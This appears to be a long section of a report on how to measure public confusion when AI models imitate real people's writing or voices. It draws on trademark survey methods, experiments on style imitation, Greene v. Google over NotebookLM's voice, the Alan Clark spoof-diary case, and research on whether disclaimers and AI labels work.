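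These guesses can change the law they are about, which is the circularity McCarthy described. James Gibson's *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007) explains why people ask for permission they don't need. Suppose a film-maker wants a character to drink a recognisable brand of soda. The law probably allows this without permission, but a lawsuit would cost far more than a licence, so she buys one. Other film-makers do the same, and audiences learn that brands appear on screen by arrangement. The brand owner can then end up with a right that no legislature granted, even though everyone has acted sensibly.

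Beebe and colleagues describe a related feedback loop that doesn't depend on licences. When courts remove even mildly confusing products from shops, buyers have less reason to check labels carefully. Less careful buyers are easier to confuse, which gives courts grounds to remove more products.

Circularity may not always be a fault. Readers think the name at the top of a column is the writer's because newspapers have long followed that convention, and newspapers follow it partly because the law punishes those who break it. That belief is as much a product of enforcement as the belief about sodas in films, yet few people would say that readers of (C) deserve no protection. A reader who thinks the columnist wrote (C) trusts its claims about the parking charge for that reason, whereas a film-goer's belief that a soda company gave consent makes no difference to the film they watch.

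Lemley and McKenna rely on this difference in *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010), where they demand proof that confusion about looser relationships affects purchases. Researchers can look for such an effect by also asking, for example, whether respondents would have read, bought or believed the thing if they had known that nobody had approved it. A user might well pay more for Grammarly's Expert Review because they believed Stephen King had agreed to take part, and in that case the mistake about approval would matter.

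Better controls don't correct for mistaken beliefs about the law. Gerald Ford's control toy didn't imitate the Jack Daniel's bottle, so the people who saw it had no reason to think about permission, and subtracting the control group's result didn't remove the legal misunderstanding. Guesses about permission could explain much of Ford's figure, since many of his respondents said only that the distillery had approved the toy. Such guesses can't explain much of the WineBud figure, where 165 of the 183 named the brewer as the maker.

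The Supreme Court's ruling on the dog toy concerned when the ordinary confusion test applies to a parody. In a concurrence joined by Justice Samuel Alito, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned lower courts to treat surveys of parodies with particular caution. Some of Ford's respondents had evidently assumed that anyone who makes fun of a brand needs permission. Surveys could also suggest the idea of permission to people who would never have thought of it in a shop. If courts let such answers decide cases, she wrote, companies rich enough to commission surveys would have an "effective veto over mockery". She wanted judges to examine how each survey was conducted and not let its result displace the other factors.

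Since the 1980s, English judges have held that a survey question must not direct people into "a field of speculation" they would never have entered on their own. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many questions about approval and make it harder to detect people who have a mistaken belief about approval but don't mention it unless asked.

Parody is one of the most common reasons to ask a model for a famous person's style. Suppose a user publishes an obvious spoof of the columnist, in which she demands free parking for her cat. Nobody thinks she wrote it, but a fifth of surveyed readers say she must have consented. A developer that counted every kind of confusion would have to block the spoof. The developer could avoid this by counting only readers who think she wrote it, or by asking readers whether her consent made any difference to them.

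### Rival experts and surveys that nobody sees

Each side in a trademark case hires its own expert, and judges have noticed that the expert's figure often suits the client. Judge Richard Posner complained of the "tricks of the survey researcher's black arts". Other judges have described receiving reports from two well-qualified experts who reached very different results.

The published cases show only part of the problem, because most surveys never reach a courtroom. Diamond and Franklyn (2014), in *Trademark Surveys*, questioned members of the International Trademark Association. Of the 172 lawyers who practised in the United States, 96 had commissioned at least one survey, and on average about a fifth of their surveys had been presented at trial. Of the 87 who could report an outcome for their most recent survey, 47 said it had helped persuade one or both sides to drop the claim or settle.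 The response rate was probably low and the sample may not be typical, but 13 survey experts who answered separately gave almost the same figure for the share of their surveys that reached trial.

Some of the missing surveys had produced unfavorable results. One lawyer reported not using a survey at trial "because of bad results". Another said the results had persuaded the client to sue somewhere that didn't require a survey. A few mentioned running small pilot studies to see whether a full survey was likely to help. Legal privilege generally protects this work, so the other side may never learn of it.

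Discarding surveys can produce a misleading figure even if every expert is honest. In the earlier example with two groups of 200 people, if true net confusion is 12%, about one survey in eight will come out above 15% by chance. A party that paid for five surveys would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one above 15%, and it could show the court only that one. Online surveys are making this cheaper, and a company that can generate thousands of texts and recruit readers for each could do it easily.

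The same selection effect complicates the evidence that surveys influence judges. Diamond and Franklyn describe a study by Dan Sarel and Howard Marmorstein of 126 cases decided between 2001 and 2006. When the two trademarks were dissimilar, plaintiffs won an injunction 4% of the time without a survey and 61.5% of the time with one that the court admitted. The surveys may have changed the judges' minds, or only plaintiffs who had found real confusion may have submitted them.

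An opposing survey is one safeguard. Lawyers rated the influence of their own surveys at 4.06 out of 7 on average when the other side also had one, and 4.84 when it didn't. But more than half of the lawyers who had commissioned surveys named cost or the client's resources as a factor in the decision. The local columnist probably couldn't pay for a survey in a dispute with a large developer, and the secretary certainly couldn't.

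Another safeguard is for experts to commit to a method before they see any answers. JurisPro's *Designing Reliable Lanham Act Surveys*, a primer for lawyers, recommends a pre-registered protocol, which is a dated plan of the method. It also recommends having two people independently classify a sample of the answers, and testing the control on a few people beforehand. A pre-registered plan stops an expert from changing the control or redefining a confused answer after a disappointing result. It doesn't stop a party from privately registering five plans and disclosing only one. To prevent that, experts would have to register every survey publicly, and litigants have little reason to agree. A plan also wouldn't improve a bad question, since an expert can commit in advance to wording that suits the client.

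Diamond and Franklyn still prefer surveys to a judge's own idea of how shoppers think. English courts have become more sceptical of surveys, and at the event that Written Description covered, the law professor Graeme Dinwoodie warned critics that they might not like what replaced them. Beebe then described a dispute between the magazine *Seventeen* and a maker of "Miss Seventeen" girdles. The judge apparently walked around the courthouse asking teenage girls whether they would think the magazine was behind the girdles. He had no control group, he named the magazine in his question, and he asked only people who were in the courthouse that day.

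## How often people mistake a model's imitation for the real person

Researchers have tested models' imitations of particular people with human judges and with software that estimates whether two texts or two voices come from the same person. Trademark confusion depends on what people believe, so only the human tests resemble a confusion survey, and even those have usually not asked who wrote or approved the text. The two kinds of test often disagree. In software tests, models given a few samples of a person's writing have mostly failed to match it, while readers have had far more trouble telling the imitation from the original.

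### Measuring the distance between two texts

Developers train authorship software on large numbers of texts by known writers. The software learns to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts by the same writer get similar lists. If you picture each list as an arrow, the cosine distance between texts a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

or one minus the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way, and it grows as they turn apart.

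Gupta and Ishihara used this measure on six models in December 2025 and January 2026. They started with Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each by 3,227 people. They kept the 2,144 people who had written at least six, then chose the 100 whose own reviews were most alike. If a person's reviews look like the work of several people, nobody can say what a good imitation of that person would be.

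To decide how close an imitation had to be, the researchers compared thousands of pairs of genuine reviews. Two reviews by the same person were 0.1967 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.3713 apart. A cut-off of 0.2648 best separated the two kinds of pair, so they counted an imitation as successful if it was closer than that to the target's real reviews.

That cut-off applies only to the embedding program they used. They chose it as the most accurate of six, and the best cut-offs for the other five ranged from about 0.12 to 0.40. Two texts 0.30 apart would count as one person's work under some of these programs and as two people's under others.

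Each model read three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. One prompt asked only for the same style. A more detailed prompt listed rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

| Model | Success, simple prompt | Success, detailed prompt | Sentences copied exactly (simple / detailed) |
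|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 / 47 |

On average, four of the six models were more than 0.44 away from their targets under both prompts, further than two strangers' reviews usually are from each other. The models also have distinctive writing styles. When Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to identify a review's writer as a human or one of the six models, it was right about 87% of the time, and simple word counts worked as well as embeddings.

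Gemini did much better, but largely by copying the reviewers' sentences. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini's version changed only "fitbit" to "the developers". It kept copying even when the prompt forbade it. Gupta and Ishihara think Claude Opus, with a far lower score and little copying, came closer to real imitation of style. A developer who measured style by the distance alone would have ranked Gemini first and missed the copying.

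Human writers also repeat themselves. When Gupta and Ishihara compared one half of each person's reviews with the other half, they found 58 identical sentences, more than any model except Gemini copied from its samples. Pet phrases are part of how others recognise a writer. The columnist who always opens with the price of a household item repeats herself on purpose, and a model that avoids reusing her phrases may leave out some of what readers would recognise her by.

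Writers whose own reviews varied least were the easiest to imitate. This link was significant for every model except DeepSeek. It was strongest for Gemini, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between how much a person's reviews varied and how far the imitation missed. How unusual a writer was made no reliable difference. This fits trademark law badly, because a court asked to protect a style would consider how distinctive it is. A writer with a plain, consistent style is easy to imitate but would have almost no chance of proving that the public connects the style with one person.

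These success rates are not corrected for noise. Genuine reviews by two different people also sometimes fall under the cut-off, and Gupta and Ishihara did not include a control set that the models wrote without seeing the samples. This hardly matters for the five models near zero, but Gemini might have achieved some of its 32.5% overall rate even if it had imitated someone else.

### Emails, blogs, poems and tweets

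An earlier experiment did include such a control. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used Enron emails, news articles, blogs and Reddit posts by 400 ordinary authors. The researchers gave a model five samples of one author's writing and a summary of another piece by that author, and asked it to write the piece from the summary. They tested models of the generation before those in the Amazon experiment, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

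Four kinds of software then judged the results. One picked the most likely author from the whole group, one decided whether two texts shared an author, one compared measurable features of style, and the commercial detector GPTZero estimated whether a machine had written the text. Wang and colleagues first checked the software on genuine writing, where the program that compared pairs of texts was right 88% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of writing.

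For four of the models, the study also produced versions from the summary alone, with no samples. These versions serve as a control, like the neutral column in the columnist's survey, which kept her subject and opinions but removed her style. The control is needed because a program trained on a blogger's posts may learn that she writes about horses and then attribute any post about horses to her. Subtracting the score without samples from the score with them gives roughly the effect of the samples, a software version of net confusion.

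The models imitated writers reasonably well in news and email but poorly in blogs and forum posts. Giving them more samples helped little, and their output was still easy to detect as machine-written. News reports leave less room for personality than columns do, and the style comparison matched genuine news articles to the right writer only 69% of the time, against 82% for blogs. The columnist's work, with its jokes about officials, is probably closer to the blogs, so the models' better results on news may not apply to her.

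*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested whether software, rather than people, could tell a model's imitation from the real person's writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts gave only the name and a topic, with no writing samples, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Classifiers separated the imitations from the real writing so well that one using eight simple features matched a large neural network.

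The most useful feature was perplexity, a measure of how surprising each word is to a language model. The human texts were more variable than the imitations, including in their vocabulary. The 3,000 real Trump tweets contained about 5,000 different words, while Gemini's 3,000 imitations, of about the same total length, contained about 600. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, which limited the generated tweets to economics and healthcare.

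Alsadhan's experiment tests whether a text can be identified as machine-written, not whether readers would attribute it to Trump, so it has no control for confusion. A classifier that has seen thousands of other tweets can easily identify a tweet as synthetic, while the same tweet can still fool someone who reads it alone on a phone.

### What readers can tell

Whitman was also one of ten well-known poets in an experiment with human readers. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed people who were not poetry experts a mix of poems by these poets and poems that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in their styles. The readers correctly identified whether a poem was human or machine-made 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they tended to take the machine's poems for human ones. Software had little trouble detecting the imitations of Whitman in Alsadhan's test, although all the models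 in that test were newer and stronger than ChatGPT 3.5.

So a poem can fool readers even when it doesn't fool software. Gupta and Ishihara similarly warn, in discussing their own results, that a scammer needs to do much less to fool a person than to fool a verification program, because recipients may not look closely at a message's style.

But Porter and Machery asked readers whether a human wrote a poem, and a reader can say yes without believing that Whitman wrote it. The legal question is about a particular person, and few experiments have tested anything like it.

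The best-known test dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without selecting the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's.

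Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from among the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to score about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. About 300 readers of philosophy blogs did roughly as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who had to say which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than chance.

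This design resembles the police line-up in the Squirt survey of the columnist's voice, and it differs from everyday reading in two ways. The participants knew that four of the five answers were fake, so they were more suspicious than someone reading an essay online. They could also compare the fakes with the real answer, which an ordinary reader cannot do. If a magazine had published one of the model's answers under Dennett's name, many more than half of its readers might have accepted it as his.

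The 20% guessing rate corrects for people picking at random but not for people picking an answer because it is fluent and sensible, as any good philosopher's would be, so a survey expert wouldn't call it a control. A proper control would have shown a second group Dennett's answers alongside those of a model trained on another philosopher. If many people in that group also mistook the model's answers for Dennett's, the votes for the Dennett model would have had little to do with his style.

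In a British experiment, Herbold and colleagues (2024) compared public figures' answers on a televised debate programme with answers a model wrote while impersonating them. A cross-section of the public judged the model's answers more authentic and more relevant than the real ones, probably because people on live television hesitate, dodge questions and lose track of their point, which a model writing out an answer does not do.

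The genuine answers in that experiment can't serve as a control, because they measure how believable real answers are rather than how much noise there is. If 60% of people accept a fake statement as a politician's and 50% accept a real one, subtracting gives 10 points, but the fake statement has misled far more than 10% of people. A better control would be an equally fluent answer to the same question that expresses the same opinions without imitating anyone's style.

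### Models trained on one author's books

The software results so far come from models that saw a few samples or only a name. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) tested what happens when a model learns from everything an author has published. Graduate students from leading American creative writing programmes, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors. 28 people with expert training in writing and 131 ordinary readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing where they came from.

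When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the students' passages, both for quality and for closeness to the author's style. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed. The odds ratio for closeness of style rose from 0.16 to 8.16, where values above 1 favour the model. Software for detecting machine-written text flagged 97% of the first set of model passages and 3% of the second. The extra training and the writing together typically cost about $81 per author.

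That is the strongest evidence against being reassured by the software tests. Gupta and Ishihara deliberately used simple prompts because they expect most wrongdoers to avoid laborious methods. They are probably right about someone faking one text message, but a publisher who wanted to sell novels in a living author's style would have good reason to spend the $81.

This result is still not evidence of confusion, because the readers only compared two imitations and said which was closer to the author's style. An expert can judge that a passage reads more like a given novelist than a student's attempt does and still be sure that the novelist wrote neither. The comparison with students does test whether the model imitates better than a skilled person could, which a confusion survey does not. To measure net confusion, the researchers would have to show readers the trained model's passage alone,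 ask who wrote it, and add a control group.

All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. The Dennett model was built on GPT-3, the poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, and even the Amazon reviews are a year old. Newer models may imitate better, so Gupta and Ishihara recommend repeating such tests regularly. Progress may be uneven, though. In the Amazon experiment, GPT 5.2 and its more expensive version, GPT 5.2 Pro, both had a success rate of zero.

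### Cloned voices

Voice cloning is more advanced than the imitation of style. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played people pairs of recordings and asked whether both had the same speaker. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, listeners said the speaker was the same about 80% of the time. In a separate test, listeners correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

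Output (D) is a recording in a voice like the columnist's with no speaker named, so a listener would need to recognise the voice and also notice that software produced it. Most listeners who know her voice will probably recognise it, but many won't notice that it is synthetic. Those who recognise it and don't notice are likely to believe she recorded the column.

Even so, the 80% doesn't measure the share of the public who would be confused. Listeners heard the real voice and the clone together, so they didn't need to know the speaker, just as people who had never heard of the columnist could do well in her voice line-up. Listeners also sometimes mistake two people with similar voices for the same person, so calculating net confusion requires subtracting how often they do this with speakers as alike as those in her line-up.

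### Greene v. Google

David Greene, who hosted National Public Radio's *Morning Edition* from 2012 to 2020, when it had some 13 million listeners, is suing Google over its product NotebookLM. He says the product speaks in his voice, and Google says the voice belongs to someone else. NotebookLM turns documents that a user uploads into a podcast in which a male and a female voice discuss them. The feature came out in September 2024, and that autumn a former colleague emailed Greene. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026), the colleague wrote, "did you license your voice to Google?"

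In January 2026, Greene sued Google in a California state court. In *Complaint*, Greene (2026) alleges that Google used recordings of his broadcasts to develop a male voice and, "regardless of the precise technical means", made it so like his that ordinary listeners believed it was his. He brought claims under California's right of publicity, which does not normally require proof of confusion, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. He did not bring a claim under the Lanham Act.

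Google's spokesman, José Castañeda, called the allegations baseless. He said that the voice was based on "a paid professional actor Google hired".

If that is true, the actor may be like the judge's hypothetical newcomer in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, who happens to sound like an established narrator, or he may be closer to Stephen Carter, whom an advertising agency hired to sound like Tom Waits. It depends on what Google asked him for, which listeners can't tell from the result.

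#### What people believed when they heard the voice

The people whom Greene and the Inquirer quote did not all make the same mistake, and some made none.

- The former colleague wondered whether Greene had licensed his voice. That is a suspicion about approval, and the colleague checked before believing it.
- Mike Pesca, a podcast host who used to work with Greene at NPR, thought "That's David Greene" as soon as he heard it. He assumed that Google had trained the tool on Greene's voice and paid him. Pesca knew that software was speaking, so he was confused only about approval.
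- A writer for the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, said one voice "sounded eerily like" Greene and went on to call it "the David Greene imposter". The writer noticed the likeness and was not fooled by it.
- A travel technology site, which the complaint lists among reviewers who compared the voice to Greene's, wrote in the quoted passage that the podcast had the flow of "your typical NPR explainer". It did not name Greene.
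- Other users thought the voices resembled the technology podcaster Leo Laporte, or the hosts of the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*.

Pesca is the only person in the list who would clearly count as confused in most trademark surveys. He worked with Greene for years and enjoys identifying the actors in television commercials, so his ear is better than most people's. We can't tell from his case, or from the friends who called Tom Waits, how common the mistake is.

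The guesses about other podcasters suggest that survey answers may include noise, because listeners who hear a warm, chatty male voice explaining a document may name whichever host they know best. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, suggests that a jury might find the voice to be "an archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery" that the system learned from a large data set. A survey could test this by playing a control group the same script in another relaxed male voice with similar "ums" and "likes". If a quarter of former *Morning Edition* listeners named Greene after hearing NotebookLM and a fifth named him after hearing the control, Google would have a strong argument that people were recognizing a general public radio style.

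#### What a score of 53 to 60% means

Greene's main technical evidence comes from a company that makes voice recognition software. It compared the NotebookLM voice with recordings from *Morning Edition* and from his current programme, *Left, Right & Center*, and reported a confidence rating of 53% to 60% on a scale from −100% to 100%. The company treats any rating above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. Its chief executive expressed confidence that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice.

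The company's 53% can't be compared with the 15% that courts often look for in a survey, so it doesn't show that Greene is well over that threshold. The survey figure is a share of people. The company's figure is a program's measure of how alike two sets of recordings are, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone has listened to NotebookLM.

The score also does not show by itself that Google copied anything. The chief executive's conclusion assumes that similar samples come from one speaker, and that if they do, Google used Greene's recordings. Under Google's account, the first assumption fails, because an actor who sounds very like Greene could also score highly. The Inquirer adds that people normally use such software to match one human voice with another, not with a synthetic one.

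The company also compared the NotebookLM voice with other NPR hosts and found little or no similarity, which counts against the idea that the software was reacting only to a public radio manner of speaking. This does not rule out that the voice came from the actor. To judge that, one would want to know how often the program gives a score of 53% or more to two different men whom listeners find hard to tell apart, and how it scores clones whose source is known. Gupta and Ishihara could interpret their distances only because they had first measured thousands of pairs of reviews whose authors they knew. A voice program's score needs the same kind of calibration, which a fixed label such as "relatively high" does not provide.

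Similarity, copying and confusion can occur in almost any combination. The examples in the table are about an imaginary broadcaster who is well known in one country.

| What happens | Software score | Were his recordings used? | Are listeners misled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor who naturally sounds like him narrates an uncredited podcast for his old audience | High | No | Many may be |
| A clone made from his broadcasts reads to students abroad who have never heard of him | High | Yes | No |
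| A model trained on thousands of presenters, including him, speaks in a bland average voice | Low | Yes | No |
| A stranger on a bad phone line says he is the broadcaster and asks a fan for money | Low | No | The fan may be |

The first and last of these would fail a standard based on confusion, and the second and third would fail one based on consent to training. A developer who relied only on the similarity score would stop the first two and allow the others.

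#### The rulings so far

Google moved the case to federal court in March 2026. It argued that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, so federal copyright law displaced his state claims. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court on 23 July in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026).

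Breyer held that the claims concerned NotebookLM's output, not Google's input. Unlike a recording, a voice can't be copyrighted, because it is not fixed in any one recording. He relied on Bette Midler's case, in which the advertisers had a licence for the song and faced liability only for imitating how she sang it. Google replied that a human had done the imitating in that case. Breyer thought that made no difference, since *Midler* concerned the imitation of a voice, whoever or whatever does it.

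The order decided only which court should hear the case, but it changes what matters in the argument. Breyer treated copying as one way Google might have taken Greene's voice, so Greene's claims can survive even if he never proves what was in the training data. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the Inquirer much the same, and said the voice doesn't have to be identical to Greene's. But in his view, Greene would have to show that enough listeners assume the voice is his to affect his reputation or his chances of earning money from it. On that view, the dispute still depends on what listeners believe, even though none of Greene's claims is a trademark claim.

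Google then filed a demurrer, arguing that the plaintiff would have no case even if all his allegations were true. Coats (2026) reported on 29 October, in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, that a California judge had overruled it. Greene's claims can go forward, but nobody has yet decided whose voice it is.

#### Who would need to hear it

A confusion survey for this case would have to choose between two audiences, as the columnist's would. People who upload a document to NotebookLM and press a button know that a machine is talking, as did the listeners who received a personalised NotebookLM podcast about their year's music from Spotify in December 2024. For these people, the useful question is the one Pesca asked, whether Greene had agreed to it.

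NotebookLM also lets users download the podcasts. Someone who receives one from a friend, or finds it on a podcast app with no mention of Google, might reasonably think that two people recorded it and that one of them is Greene. He told the Inquirer that he worries about the voice lending credibility to conspiracy theories. That harm would fall mostly on these listeners. A survey is also most likely to miss them, because nobody keeps a list of them.

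## Whether labels and disclaimers remove confusion

A model could easily label every pastiche as an imitation, but a label may not be enough to prevent the harm done when people mistake an imitation for the real thing. In 1998 a London newspaper lost a case over a spoof column that had its real writer's name printed on it.

### The spoof diary of Alan Clark

Alan Clark was a Conservative politician and military historian whose diaries, frank about his politics and his private life, had sold about 210,000 copies. After the party chose him to stand for Kensington and Chelsea, the Evening Standard began a weekly column called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", written by the journalist Peter Bradshaw and printed with Clark's photograph. The events were absurd, but Clark complained that the column also used his real dates, places and movements. Marks (1998), in *Clark scores a victory but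 strikes a blow*, reports that a line in bold print named Bradshaw as the author, while the Irish Times' *A hoot of a Clark diary by any standard* describes a "tiny by-line".

The Standard's editor, Max Hastings, had once offered Clark £60,000 a year to write a genuine diary, and Clark had turned him down. So a reader who thought Clark was writing for the paper believed something Hastings had tried to arrange.

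Clark brought two claims. The first was passing off, which in English law requires goodwill, a misrepresentation that leads to confusion or deception, and actual or likely damage (Mann, 2025, in *Oddur Fridriksson v Samherji HF*). Clark's goodwill was his standing with people who bought his books. The misrepresentation was the way the Standard presented the column, and he feared that readers put off by the column would not buy his next volume of diaries. The second claim was false attribution of authorship under section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which gives people a right not to have someone else's work credited to them, even if they have no goodwill.

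Passing off and false attribution treat a divided audience differently, according to a digest of *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*. Suppose 70% of readers see the joke and 30% think Clark wrote the column. The 30% can be enough for passing off, where the question is whether one reasonable reading misleads a substantial number of people more than momentarily. For false attribution, the judge must decide on the column's single meaning, so the 30% is not enough by itself. Clark won both claims, so Mr Justice Lightman must have thought that the column as a whole credited Clark.

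The newspaper argued the diary was too "whimsical and ludicrous" to fool ordinary people. Clark produced 22 witnesses who had been fooled, three of them Conservative MPs. Lightman thought people probably skimmed the Standard, and held that it was no defence that "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent" readers would have understood. He said the paper had "succeeded too well in making the articles look real". Readers who briefly believed the headline and then saw Bradshaw's name would not have counted as confused, but many evidently never reached the name.

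Libel law treats disclaimers differently from passing off. In a 1995 case, a newspaper printed the faces of two soap opera actors on near-naked bodies, with an article explaining that someone had made the pictures without their consent. According to the barristers' chambers 5RB, the actors couldn't base a claim on the pictures or headline alone, because the court judges the whole article as an ordinary reader would understand it. An explanation in the text can therefore defeat a libel claim even if some people never read it, whereas in passing off it helps only to the extent that it reaches people. Passing off is the better model for a confusion standard, because such a standard depends on what readers actually believe.

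Lightman allowed the parody but, according to The Irish Times' *Clark wins case over spoof diary using his name*, barred the Standard from publishing it without making clear that Clark was not the author. The Standard put the correction in the headline, where the mistake had started, by renaming the column "Not Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". It also blacked out the eyes in the photograph.

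Satirists still disliked the ruling, and Bradshaw thought politicians could use it to suppress criticism. Marks expected little effect on the satirical magazine *Private Eye*, because people who buy it know it is satire. The magazine itself serves as a label, which a column copied from a chatbot onto a news site lacks.

In the 2025 case, the imitator deliberately left out a label. An Icelandic artist built a fake website for the fishing company Samherji that falsely showed the company apologising for a bribery scandal. He told the court that the work needed some deception to be effective. The Fishing Daily, which covers the British and Irish industry, reported the apology as genuine. The artist then disclosed the hoax, but only in Iceland. The disclosure did not help him, and Sir Anthony Mann refused him permission to appeal. The artist had also painted "We're sorry" in huge letters on a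 Reykjavik museum. The lower court judge had contrasted the painting with the website, because nobody could mistake the painting for an official statement by the company.

### A longer notice on the dog toy

Keyes tested how much a clearer disclaimer would reduce confusion about the Bad Spaniels dog toy. By 2023 VIP Products had replaced the small disclaimer on the hang tag with a prominent one that described the toy as a parody, denied any affiliation with Jack Daniel's and more or less gave the correct answers to the questions in the 2015 survey. Keyes asked 211 likely buyers of dog toys the same questions, using the same quotas to select them.

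| | Small disclaimer, 2015 | Parody notice, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked the toy to Jack Daniel's | 62 of 211 (29.4%) | 67 of 211 (31.7%) |
| of whom, only as having approved it | 23 | 5 |
| of whom, only as having a business connection | 4 | 21 |
| of whom, in other ways, such as naming it as the maker | 35 | 41 |

With the notice, far fewer people thought that Jack Daniel's had approved the toy, but far more thought that the two companies were connected somehow. The total number of people who held one of these two beliefs went from 27 to 26. Keyes suggests that the explicit wording persuaded people that VIP needed no approval but left them with the impression that a relationship must exist. The notice may also have prompted some answers by naming Jack Daniel's, as the 2015 disclaimer may have done.

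The survey covers only one product, and Keyes reports no control group for 2023. He compared his result with one from eight years earlier, and the two internet surveys differed slightly in whom they accepted as respondents. Chance could account for the rise of 2.4 points in the total, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 11. So the notice may have reduced confusion, but not by much. The notice was also easier to read in the survey than it would be in a shop, because respondents saw the back of the tag on their screens, while a buyer would have to take the tag off the toy.

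A fuller test needs four groups. For output B, the imitation of the columnist under an invented byline, two groups would read the imitation and two would read the neutral column, with the same notice shown to one group in each pair. If the notice named the columnist, responses to the labelled neutral column would show how many people mentioned her only because they had just read her name.

American judges disagree about disclaimers. Keyes quotes a 2002 appeal ruling that noted research finding that disclaimers using "brief negator words such as 'no' or 'not'" are generally ineffective. He lists a 2011 appeal ruling as more receptive. In that case the disclaimer was on a splash screen, a page that visitors see before they reach the site itself, so they saw the warning before the content.

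### Whether people notice an AI label and believe it

A label on a model's output usually discloses that a machine made it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition written by ChatGPT. For about half, a line directly under the text read "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." Participants rated the text and drafted a message retelling it to a friend. The researchers then asked them whether anything had indicated who wrote the text.

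Only 41.5% of those who had seen the line could name ChatGPT as the source, and the rest said the text gave no source. Some may have read the line and forgotten it within minutes, which for this purpose is as bad as not reading it. Those who remembered it tended to be better educated and to know more about nutrition. The line did not affect how trustworthy people found the text.

This is a serious problem for a remedy that depends on small print. Suppose 40% of readers would mistake output (C), the column under the columnist's own byline, for her work. If a note below it corrected everyone who noticed it, and 41.5% did, the share still fooled would be

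40% × (1 − 0.415) = 23.4%,

which is above the 15% that courts often accept. The true figure would probably be higher, because the calculation assumes that readers who would be fooled are as likely as anyone else to notice the note. Inattentive readers are more likely to be fooled and less likely to read to the end.

Labels that people notice have a modest effect. In two experiments with AI-generated images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels lowered belief in the claim a post implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and shifts of this size are small.) People's stated willingness to share the posts fell by less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which tested labels on text with a random sample of British adults, found that they lowered perceived accuracy but had few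 broader effects.

Clearer warnings can do more. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video in which a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Viewers rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, the average was 2.14 for people who saw a deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for those warned beforehand that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 for those who saw a version with the confession obscured by noise. The warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect, but most warned viewers still relied on the confession, including people who said they believed the warning.

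Clark and Lewandowsky point out that everyone in the story was fictional, so some participants may have answered as if the confession were part of the plot. They also asked about guilt, not about who made the video. A viewer can know that a confession is fake and still think worse of the man, and a confusion survey would count that viewer as not confused. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also found only a modest effect, after showing the warning on its own for at least five seconds. Few websites would do that, so warnings would probably be less effective in ordinary use.

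When only some items carry a warning label, people also find the rest more believable, even after someone explains the labelling policy to them, according to the research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar result, in which labels on generated images made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. If most developers labelled their models' imitations, a fraudster's unlabelled imitation of the columnist could become more convincing.

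### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which this applies. Its definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so it includes a form of confusion test. If the deepfake is part of an evidently satirical or fictional work, the deployer may disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

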